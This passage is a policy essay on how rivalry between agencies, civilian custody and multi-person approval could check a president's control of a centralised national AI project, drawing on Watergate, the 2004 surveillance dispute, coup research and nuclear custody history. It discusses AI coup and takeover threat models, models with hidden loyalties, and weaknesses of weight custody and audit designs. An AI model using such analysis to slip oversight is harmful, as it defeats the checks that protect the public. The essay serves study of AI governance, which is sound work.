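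Rivalry between agencies checked Richard Nixon after the Watergate break-in in June 1972. Six days after the break-in, he approved a plan for the CIA to warn the FBI that tracing the burglars' money would expose CIA operations. The CIA's deputy director delivered the message, and the FBI delayed some interviews for about two weeks. But the CIA wouldn't put the request in writing, so the FBI continued its investigation. Meanwhile, the FBI's second-in-command, Mark Felt, was passing information to The Washington Post. The CIA didn't want to be blamed for a cover-up and the FBI wanted to finish its case, so neither needed to care much about the Constitution to resist the plan.

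### Separating powers inside the executive

In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Neal Katyal, who had just persuaded the Supreme Court to reject President George W. Bush's military commissions, proposed using this rivalry deliberately. He argues that party loyalty often leads Congress to pass open-ended laws or none, which leaves the important decisions to the executive branch. He therefore wants checks there too, as a second-best substitute for checks by Congress.

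Katyal would give agencies overlapping jobs, so that the State and Defense departments, for instance, have to convince each other. Career officials would need enough job security to object without fear. Someone neutral would also have to settle legal disputes between agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settles them now, but it also advises the president, and he thinks that tempts its lawyers to say what the president wants to hear. He would give the disputes to a separate director of adjudication, whom the president could overrule.

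The president's power to overrule the agencies makes the plan easier to reconcile with the theory of the unitary executive, but also limits what it can achieve. A president would have to choose knowingly between two agencies' views, but could still choose the unlawful one.

Career officials also have less protection than Katyal hoped for. He admired the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets diplomats object to a policy without being punished. In January 2017 about 1,000 of them used it to oppose Donald Trump's travel ban, and the White House told them to accept the policy or leave. In early 2026 the federal personnel office issued a rule that lets the president remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 career officials who influence policy. Losing these protections matters even more if Michaels, in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, is right that rival groups within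 the bureaucracy now provide some of the checks the founders assigned to the three branches.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, helps explain why agencies can resist a president who formally commands them. In one of his models, policy results from bargaining between officials who see different parts of a problem and defend their own organisations. The president is the strongest bargainer but depends on the others to provide information and carry out the resulting policy.

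Allison's history also shows that rivalry between agencies can delay action. On 4 October 1962 officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The plane didn't fly until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should go. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison's bargaining model underrates presidents, who choose most of the participants and decide whom to listen to. Both seem right about different situations. Agencies have most influence when a president needs their cooperation or isn't paying attention, and least when the president has a clear goal and can exclude them.

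### The surveillance revolt of 2004

In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications without warrants and to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk. He renewed the programme about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. For the first year and a half, the White House let only one OLC lawyer, John Yoo, know about it. Even the NSA's lawyers weren't allowed to read his legal opinions.

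That secrecy kept rivals away from the programme until new officials took over. Jack Goldsmith became head of OLC in October 2003. He and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, concluded that Yoo's analysis was badly flawed and that they couldn't defend part of the programme. They convinced the deputy attorney general, James Comey, and then Attorney General John Ashcroft. Ashcroft fell seriously ill before the next renewal, leaving Comey in charge.

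On the evening of 10 March 2004 Bush's chief of staff and his counsel, Alberto Gonzales, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Comey got there first. Ashcroft refused to sign and pointed out that Comey now held the attorney general's powers. The next day Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales signing in the attorney general's place. Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to make changes. He later wrote that he had been thinking of the resignations that damaged Nixon in 1973.

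The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk later that month, and Bush narrowed the groups whose communications it could intercept. But the warrantless interception continued until January 2007, and the bulk collection of phone records never stopped. Even the internet collection resumed in July 2004, after the secret surveillance court approved it under a different law.

The revolt made the president retreat on a secret programme within days. It began as a legal disagreement between a few individuals, but it worked because they led the Justice Department, whose certification the programme's procedures called for. The president also could not have hidden the loss of the leaders of both the department and the FBI eight months before an election. The objectors wanted a lawful surveillance programme rather than none, so they accepted most of the existing one once they had a better legal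 argument for it.

Goldsmith argues more broadly in his 2012 book *Power and Constraint* that lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and human rights groups watched presidents after 2001 more closely than in any earlier war, and that they were effective because they used each other's work. In 2004, for example, the CIA's inspector general completed a critical report on brutal interrogations, newspapers published the leaked legal opinion that had permitted them, and Goldsmith withdrew the opinion. In his view this scrutiny also strengthened the presidency, because the policies that survived it, many of which Barack Obama kept, had more legitimacy.

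The book is persuasive about how much presidents had to change, but it overstates what the network could see. A year after it came out, Edward Snowden revealed the phone-records programme. Government lawyers, the surveillance court and the Intelligence committees had all known about it, but none had stopped it or told the public how far it went.

### Why rulers divide their armed forces

Many rulers have encouraged rivalry on purpose by building presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin has studied it with data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, and her *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) adds evidence from 16 case studies.

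De Bruin finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with other forces, mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist the plotters rather than because the plotters have more trouble coordinating. But counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she explains that the army resents its new competitor, and that having several forces also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war.

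Setting up a rival force to guard against a coup can go wrong, as it did in Ghana. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* highlights this case from De Bruin's book. President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment, and army officers resented its better treatment. They overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad, and the guard fought them for hours before giving up.

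These findings are easy to misapply to presidential power, because De Bruin measures whether rulers survive attacks by their own forces. In an executive coup, the ruler is the attacker, and a presidential guard might well carry it out. De Bruin also warns, in an interview with Hamilton College, that counterbalancing can create incentives to repress civilians. In a 2016 study of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, Sheena Greitens similarly found that rulers who feared coups tended to split up their security services. The divided services used more violence against the public because they gathered worse intelligence and had reasons to outdo each other.

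The research is more relevant to threats against the president. A president who feared a project head like the one in Forethought's Project Prometheus scenario might divide the AI systems between two agencies, so that each had a reason to resist a takeover by the other. Congress would benefit from this division if the plotter were a general or a project head, but not if the plotter were the president and both agencies obeyed the president's orders. The civil-war finding is also a reason not to arm two rival AI systems, though nobody knows whether a finding about soldiers would apply to machines.

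### What another agency would need

Suppose a military command ran the project and assured the president that its newest system would refuse unlawful orders. The Energy Department might doubt this. Its national laboratories have supercomputers and staff cleared for nuclear secrets, so they could test the system. But they would need a copy of it and records of its behavior, and the energy secretary would have to be willing to report a bad result and able to stay in office afterwards.

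A single project could deprive rival agencies of both information about the AI system and the ability to judge it. The project's managers would decide who saw the system, just as the White House decided who saw Yoo's opinions. If they also merged the leading labs, the Energy Department would struggle to find experts or AI systems independent of the project. The president could also dismiss an energy secretary who resisted.

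Dismissing officials can damage a president, as Bush recognised in 2004, but the damage depends on outsiders understanding the quarrel. Had Comey resigned, he could have explained why in general terms to reporters who knew what a wiretap was. An energy secretary who resigned over a classified test of an AI system might struggle to say anything specific enough to alarm people.

### Agency disputes over AI in 2026

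Officials disagreed a great deal about AI in 2026, including within the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's strongest model even though the department's leaders called the company a supply-chain risk. Senior NSA officials argued that without the model it would be much harder to fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The department let them use it on an "experimental" basis. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could wait.

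The NSA's position weakened a punishment that a judge later found unconstitutional. But the NSA was also demanding a powerful hacking tool, so this rivalry left the executive with more AI capability. The rivalry was possible only because several labs sell to the government. The Pentagon replaced Claude on nearly all its classified systems with other companies' models, while the NSA kept Mythos. Under a single project, both would have had the same supplier.

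The Commerce Department did worse in its dispute with national security officials over who should test new models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with the main labs, but Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, proposed a testing centre under the director of national intelligence. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) says intelligence agencies should help with testing but not run it, because the NSA isn't expert in risks such as biological weapons. This gap in expertise is a good practical argument for Katyal's overlapping mandates.

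The White House instead silenced the weaker side. Hadas Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that in May CAISI had to delete its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within days of posting it. Gold also reports that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies. CAISI had little to bargain with, since it had a staff of about 30 and less than $15 million a year. Some officials complained that the June order on early access, which favoured the NSA, gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal.

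CAISI's leaders did not last long either. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had complained that Cairncross was moving too slowly on AI. Yet both men kept their jobs and gained influence from the order. Officials could evidently disagree with each other and keep their jobs if the president still trusted them.

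Personal influence counted for more than any agency's expertise in the restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the Commerce Department's order to a struggle between people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but this had little effect on the decision. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to restore access, and the government lifted the restriction after two weeks, without a public explanation. Anthropic benefited from the disagreement, but a company with fewer allies might not have.

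There is little public evidence that the Energy Department took part in these disputes, and the June order doesn't name it. Some legislators have considered moving CAISI to the department, partly because of the department's national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but a move was unlikely soon, according to Transformer.

The disputes did more to inform Congress than to block the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its test results. Seventeen days later a Republican senator, Ted Budd, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible and keep working alongside the NSA. He sent copies to Bessent, Wiles and the NSA's director (Budd 2026). In August a Democratic congressman wrote to ask about CAISI's loss of leaders and unpublished findings (Khanna 2026), but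 neither legislator could compel an answer with a letter. By then CAISI had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with its British counterpart, so the ban was not total.

### Did a shared task force end the disagreements?

A task force can preserve rivalry between agencies if its members keep their own experts and can report separately. The government already had a body somewhat like this. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group, led by what is now CAISI, that brought together specialists from departments including Commerce, Defense and Energy to test models for national security risks. The group included more than ten agencies by May 2026 and gave officials a place to compare results, but it didn't protect CAISI from the White House that month.

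The Super Intelligence Force is closer to the president, and press accounts name no members from Commerce or Energy, though the full list may be longer. The members' agencies keep their separate budgets and staff, so their differences remain. But the force is preparing a single report for the president, which gives its members a reason to settle disagreements privately. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force's chair, Jay Clayton, had received mostly positive reviews in Washington two weeks after his appointment. That may mean he was managing the rivalries well, or that the hard decisions hadn't come up yet.

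The encryption discoveries were a harder test, because the NSA and CAISI both knew about the labs' progress. CAISI belongs to the institute that sets civilian encryption standards, which has more reason than the NSA to want weak encryption replaced quickly and openly. If the two disagreed about how long to keep the discoveries secret, the public had seen no sign of it by early December.

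## Military custody of AI and civilian control of the armed forces

An agency that disagrees with the armed forces can argue, leak or withhold a signature, but can't defeat them by force. Democracies therefore rely on civilian control of the military. Elected civilians decide when and why the military uses force, and officers carry out lawful orders even when they think the civilians are mistaken. If the armed forces held a fused project's strongest systems, it would matter a great deal which civilians controlled the military.

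### Two theories and two dangers

Samuel Huntington described two ways of controlling an army in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). In objective control, civilians leave professional officers to run military affairs, and the officers stay out of politics. In subjective control, one civilian group makes the army serve its own interests. Huntington distrusted subjective control because civilians are never a single group. He pointed out that when the English Parliament fought the Crown over the army in the seventeenth century, the king was as much a civilian as Parliament was.

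Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) compares civilians and the military to an employer and an employee. Civilians delegate a job to officers who know more about it, then decide how closely to monitor them. Officers can do the job as the civilians want or "shirk", which for Feaver includes dragging their feet or leaking to get an order changed. In simplified form, an officer who would gain *B* by shirking obeys if *p* × *C* > *B*, where *p* is the chance of punishment and *C* is its severity. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may advise against a foolish policy but shouldn't sabotage it.

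An AI system that works as designed gains nothing by shirking, and its logs could show what the officers using it had done. But American officers answer to both the president and Congress. If only the president can read the logs, they give officers more reason to obey the president without giving them more reason to be honest with Congress.

Civilian control can fail in two ways. The military could escape the president's control, for instance if a general used the project's systems for his own ends. Or the president could use the military without any check from other civilians, including legislators and judges. A measure against one danger can worsen the other. Weapons that respond only to the president's codes would stop a rogue general, but they would also prevent a loyal general from blocking an unlawful order. South Korea's martial law failed partly because commanders stalled, which would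 be shirking under Feaver's theory.

### Who kept the bomb

The United States faced this problem after the Second World War, when it had to decide who would keep the atomic bomb. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission of nine, with an administrator to run the programme from day to day. Serving officers could sit on the commission or be the administrator. People who broke the secrecy rules could go to prison for ten years. The House committee at first held a single day of hearings.

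Manhattan Project scientists went to Washington to lobby against the bill, largely because they feared permanent military control of research. Truman's budget advisers objected that a president could hardly direct or dismiss the commissioners. Truman supported the bill at first but later abandoned it.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December for a commission of five full-time civilians. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the military's case, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg won a compromise that created a Military Liaison Committee. Its officers could object to the commission's decisions on military matters, and the service secretaries could take the objection to the president. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It took the bomb from the army by giving the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the material for bombs and the plants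 that made it, but it let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bombs in January 1947. Its custody was partly a formality, since soldiers still guarded the storage sites and knew how to assemble the weapons. In July 1948, while Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for custody. He argued that the forces needed to train with the weapons and that a handover during a surprise attack would waste time. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that civilian control mattered more than efficiency. Truman refused because, according to Forrestal's diary, he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. Two months later a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left that decision to the president.

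Civilian custody soon began to weaken. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, Truman sent bombs without their nuclear cores to bases in Britain and the Pacific. In April 1951 he transferred nine cores to the Air Force. Dwight Eisenhower dispersed many more weapons, and by the end of the 1950s the military held most of the stockpile. Designers had also begun to seal the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer hold the cores separately. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson ordered the commission to transfer its remaining finished weapons to the military.

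Each step toward military custody had a practical reason, such as a war, a shorter warning time or a better design, and none required Congress to pass a new law. Civilian custody protected the president against the military for a few years, but it never gave Congress a way to stop a president who wanted to move the weapons.

### Locks that restrain everyone except the president

As civilian custody ended, the government came to rely on locks and procedures. In 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in Europe. These are coded switches that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a number its crew doesn't normally have. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with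 a nuclear weapon. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, and normally a second crew in another bunker must do the same.

A code lock does not restrain the people who set the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that entering it would not slow a launch. The Air Force denies this.

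Locks on nuclear weapons and rules requiring two officers to act together restrain the people below the president. The president alone can order a launch, without the defence secretary's agreement. The usual justification is that enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour of launch, leaving only minutes to decide. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, and they have a duty to refuse it if it is clearly unlawful. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led the nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that he would have refused to carry out such an order. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

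An episode in January 2021 shows how a check on the president can weaken civilian control. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril*, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that Trump might act rashly and told the officers who handle nuclear orders to make sure that he himself was involved. The chairman is the president's senior military adviser but does not command the nuclear forces. Even people who found Milley's action reassuring had reason to worry about a general placing himself between an elected president and the armed forces.

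### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In June 2026, Harrigan proposed an amendment that would have the Pentagon assess the value of leading a centralised, highly secure AGI project, including the project's chain of command (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Pentagon would also consider the Energy Department's practices for handling atomic secrets as a model for keeping advanced AI from spreading. The amendment doesn't mention a civilian custodian.

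Custody of model weights protects much less than custody of bombs, because someone can copy weights without removing the original. An inspector counting bombs can notice that one is missing, but a civilian agency could check every weight file daily and never learn that a military command had made its own copy.

AI is also in constant use, whereas no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. One person can make every decision to use nuclear weapons. But if officials gave the project's systems 100,000 tasks a day and the president spent a minute on each, one day's tasks would take 69 days without sleep. The president would have to delegate, and much of the practical control would pass to whoever wrote the standing permissions.

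The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold every bomb without interrupting civilian services such as pensions. A general-purpose model might plan air strikes, translate intercepted calls and process benefit claims, so a custodian who cut it off to stop an abuse could also halt routine government work. An agency that obtained permission to use the model for one purpose might also be able to use it for another under the same permission.

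For presidential power, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that nuclear weapons are almost useless against domestic opponents. A president cannot use one to arrest a senator or read a newspaper's email. Leaving nuclear weapons to one person's judgement therefore creates risks abroad but gives that person little help in ignoring Congress. AI good enough for surveillance and policing would make it easier for a president to ignore Congress.

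### Dividing a model among three organisations

Suppose the government considers searching a database of Americans' messages and sending armed drones into an American city. The search requires a copy of the model and computers to run it on. The drone operation also requires someone able to direct weapons. A lab, a civilian agency and a military command could divide the work in several ways.

| | Military custody | Lab custody | Civilian custody |
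|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights | Command | Lab | Agency |
| Runs the computers | Command | Lab | Lab, on sealed machines |
| Approves tasks | Command | Agency | Agency |
| Directs weapons | Command | Command | Command |
| Could search the messages alone | Command | Lab | Nobody |
| Could send the AI-run drones alone | Command | Nobody | Nobody |

If the lab has both the weights and the computers, it can search the messages without the agency's approval unless the machines enforce that requirement. Under civilian custody, sealed machines would decrypt the weights only for tasks the agency had signed, and the lab couldn't copy the weights. This works only if the lab has deleted its own copy, which a company that sells the model to other customers won't do.

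The agency would also be too slow to approve each shot in a missile defence battle, so it would have to approve such uses in advance as a class. The command could then do anything within that class without asking again. A broad emergency permission could therefore give the military custody in practice, even if the files stayed with the agency.

Dividing the work restrains a president less than it restrains the organisations, because the agency and the command both take the president's orders. The lab is the only participant that the president can't simply direct. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their people depend on or prevent its use. That requirement is reasonable for a weapon during a battle, but if it applied to every task,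 it would stop the lab from enforcing a refusal. The restriction covers companies and adversaries, so it wouldn't stop a separate public body from holding a key.

Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. That may not take much, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Dividing the systems among several generals would not be enough to apply this limit to the president, who is commander-in-chief of all the armed forces.

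### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, says has never had a clear definition.

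The directive determines which weapons need an extra review, and neither prohibits nor permits any type of weapon, according to Lawfare. It is often mistaken for a ban. Senior officials carry out this review in addition to the ordinary weapons review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A system that can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended must break it off or ask for further instructions. If its operation changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

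It is unclear how much the senior review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the system involved and the expected duration, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, an AI policy database. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the waiver policy among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

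NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and to review it every year after that, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". According to DefenseScoop (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent harm to Americans and allies while rewriting the policy so quickly. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December.

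A revised directive might still leave out much of a fused project. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That seems right, because a model can have more influence over who dies than the drone that carries the explosive. Even that definition wouldn't cover a model that decides whom the government should investigate.

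The directive also restrains the president only indirectly. The Pentagon can change it without asking Congress, and it doesn't specify what a weapon should do if the president gives it an unlawful order. It protects better against faulty machines and careless officers than against the president.

### The 2027 defence bill and a command for robots

Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by putting them in the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. Liang reports that its AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon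 would keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records could be the most useful part of the draft, because investigators could use them to find out who had selected a target even if every officer involved kept quiet. But the Pentagon would still initially decide who could read them. Its testing office would have to check that the systems worked in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also requires compliance with international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. That list, as Liang quotes it, doesn't name the domestic laws that limit how a president can use the armed forces.

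The House committee's version, from 5 June, is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, but still tells it to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Congress was still considering safeguards at the end of October (Price 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

The Pentagon is planning to bring its scattered drone programmes together. The Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims to choose the command's first commander by 7 January 2027 and have it operating by 1 October that year, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would have "service-like authorities",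 which suggests some of the powers the Army and Navy have to buy equipment and train their own people.

There is a good military case for a single drone command, since separate programmes can duplicate each other's work and buy incompatible equipment. The Senate draft would also keep some division of authority, because the new command would train and prepare the forces but use them through other commands. A general who wanted to misuse the drones would then need another commander's help, but a president could give orders to both commanders.

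Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs a statute, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth might assemble much of the command from powers he already has, as presidents did when they moved nuclear bombs into military custody.

### Using the military at home

The main legal limit on domestic use of the armed forces is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes using them to enforce the law a crime unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute violations, and it has almost never done so.

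The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which has its roots in the 1790s. It lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when rebellion or obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of constitutional rights that a state doesn't protect. George H. W. Bush used it at the governor's request during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. A modern court might review that decision more closely, but it would start from that precedent.

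In June 2025 President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard, whom the governor normally commands, and sent them to Los Angeles with 700 Marines. In September Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by having troops set up perimeters, block traffic and control crowds. An appeals court put Breyer's order on hold.

In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let a similar deployment in Chicago go ahead while the case continued. A statute lets the president call up the Guard if he can't execute the laws "with the regular forces". The administration read this as civilian officers, such as immigration agents. The majority thought the phrase probably meant the regular military, so the statute would apply only where the military could lawfully enforce the law, and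 the government hadn't shown that the military could do so in Illinois. Eight days after the ruling, Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

The ruling was preliminary and did not address the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, wrote that the ruling could lead presidents to rely more on the regular military. An appeals court let another deployment continue that month in Washington, D.C., where the president commands the local Guard directly.

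Automated forces would weaken some of the limits that mattered in these cases. Governors could object because the president was taking their soldiers, who had jobs and families in the states involved. They would have no such claim to a federal drone force. But the public would still see armed drones in the streets, and someone could ask a judge to stop them.

The Posse Comitatus Act would be harder to apply to software than to troops. Courts usually distinguish troops who take a direct part in enforcement from troops who only support the police, and other statutes let the military lend equipment and share information from its normal operations. If a military command's model produced a list of people for civilian agents to arrest, government lawyers would probably call the list shared information. If the command gave the agents a copy of the model to run themselves, the armed forces might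 not be taking part at all.

Congress could avoid this problem by restricting particular uses of AI, whichever agency runs the system. But according to Liang, the Senate committee's draft has less specific protections for Americans against domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals.

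## Rules that would divide control of a national project

A law that forbids a use of AI protects people only if somebody outside the chain of command can discover a breach and stop it. Several proposals would help outsiders do that, each by restoring something a fused project could take from overseers, such as information, expertise, time or people who can refuse orders.

### Several labs, or many users of one project

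The simplest way to divide control is to keep the labs separate, which Forethought advises unless other risks make a merger necessary. If the government centralises anyway, Forethought recommends in its paper on coups that it partner with companies rather than nationalise them, and that several organisations sell access to the systems the project trains.

How widely an AI capability should be shared depends on what it does. Only a few people should be able to use AI for weapons research, though more than one government body should oversee them. Hacking tools should go first to people who secure critical systems. AI for political strategy should be public where possible. Where it can't be public, trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, should get the same access as the head of state. If a capability is too dangerous to share even with these outsiders, they should at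 least see records of its use.

Sharing access to the president's model would restore expertise as a check, because a committee could use the model to test what officials say about it. Sharing would do little about the problem of obedient AI, which doesn't depend on the president having a more capable model than others. If several companies resold one project's model, any hidden loyalty in it would reach all their customers, so separate labs would still be safer.

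### Five keyholders

A law-following AI could itself refuse unlawful orders. Another approach is to require approval from more than one person, as the two-officer rule for launching missiles does. Forethought suggests this for large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and possibly a court that could veto unlawful orders. Harris and Harris ask how many independent sign-offs a major decision should need and which decisions count as major, but don't answer either question.

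**Illustration.** Suppose the project needs permission from a panel of five keyholders to search Americans' messages. Each would approve an improper request with probability 0.3 and a proper one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of the five approve an improper request is C(5, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(5−*k*), where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. Adding up the cases that meet each threshold gives these results:

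| Approvals required | Improper request passes | Proper request passes |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% | 95% |
| At least three of five | 16% | 99.9% |
| At least four of five | 3% | 98% |
| All five | 0.2% | 77% |

The protection depends on the keyholders deciding independently. If all five rely on the same misleading briefing, they may all make the same decision, and the chance of approval goes back to 30%. The risk is greater if one person can replace the keyholders. Five loyalists who would each approve an improper request with probability 0.95 would let it through 98% of the time, even under the four-of-five rule. The panel would then provide little more than some delay and publicity while the president replaced its members.

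After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss any keyholder in the executive branch. Congress can't easily hold a key, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that it may not give executive power to an official whom it can remove. That leaves judges and the labs. Judges could approve searches of messages much as they approve warrants, and for domestic searches, one judge's key would probably protect people better than five keys inside the executive branch. Judges would be badly placed to approve a military operation, though. A contract could give a lab a key, but the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to make sure no company can block a system they depend on.

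### Records, audits and expiry dates

Overseers also need to know what the project has done. Forethought's 2026 list of policy ideas proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. It notes that government contracts often forbid companies to retain data, so an agency may hold the only copy. Agencies can't lawfully destroy federal records without the approval of the National Archives, but the president can dismiss the head of the Archives. Keeping a second copy with GAO, outside the executive branch, would be safer.

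AI systems might also report on themselves. Forethought suggests that they automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with congressional subpoenas automatically, or whether another AI could audit it without revealing secrets. These are research questions rather than working designs. A president would probably object that such a system weakens the executive's control over classified information.

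Outside auditors could check whether those records are accurate. Forethought wants them to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of the weights and storing it in several places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would reveal secret retraining of the approved model, but not that an agency was running a different model.

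Harris and Harris add that overseers should talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers. Dozens of people in the labs and the government complained to them that labs' policy teams filter what officials hear. A project's leaders could filter what Congress hears in the same way. It also matters that auditors hired by GAO would report to Congress, while those under the White House accord answer to the companies.

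An expiry date on the project's powers would give Congress the same leverage it has over the Defense Production Act, because either house could end a power by declining to renew it. But legislators may renew the powers out of habit, as they usually have with that act. The date should also apply to something the project can't do without, such as permission to run on classified networks. An expiry date on the safeguards would instead give leverage to the president, who could veto their renewal.

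### AI tools for Congress and the courts

AI tools could save legislators and judges time. Forethought recommends training, custom software, technical fellowships and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI might help members of Congress negotiate and draft a bill quickly after an abuse of power. They also ask whether courts should still defer to the executive's expertise once AI gives judges comparable expertise.

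Congress's AI tools would have to run on machines that the executive can't read, since a committee's questions would reveal what it was investigating. The tools also depend on separate labs, because if the project were the only supplier of frontier AI, the president could decide how good they were.

None of these rules would let an injured person sue. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of a new right to damages when the federal government uses AI to violate someone's rights. This right would work only if victims could find out what had happened to them, so it would also require good records.

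### What a president could cancel alone

| Rule | How to adopt it | Could a president cancel it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the labs separate | Statute forbidding a merger | Not if a statute requires it |
| Share access to the project's models | Statute, or contracts with the labs | Yes, unless a statute requires it |
| Approval by several people | Statute, contract or presidential order | An order, yes; under a statute, the president could still replace executive keyholders |
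| Records open to Congress | Statute | No, but officials could disobey |
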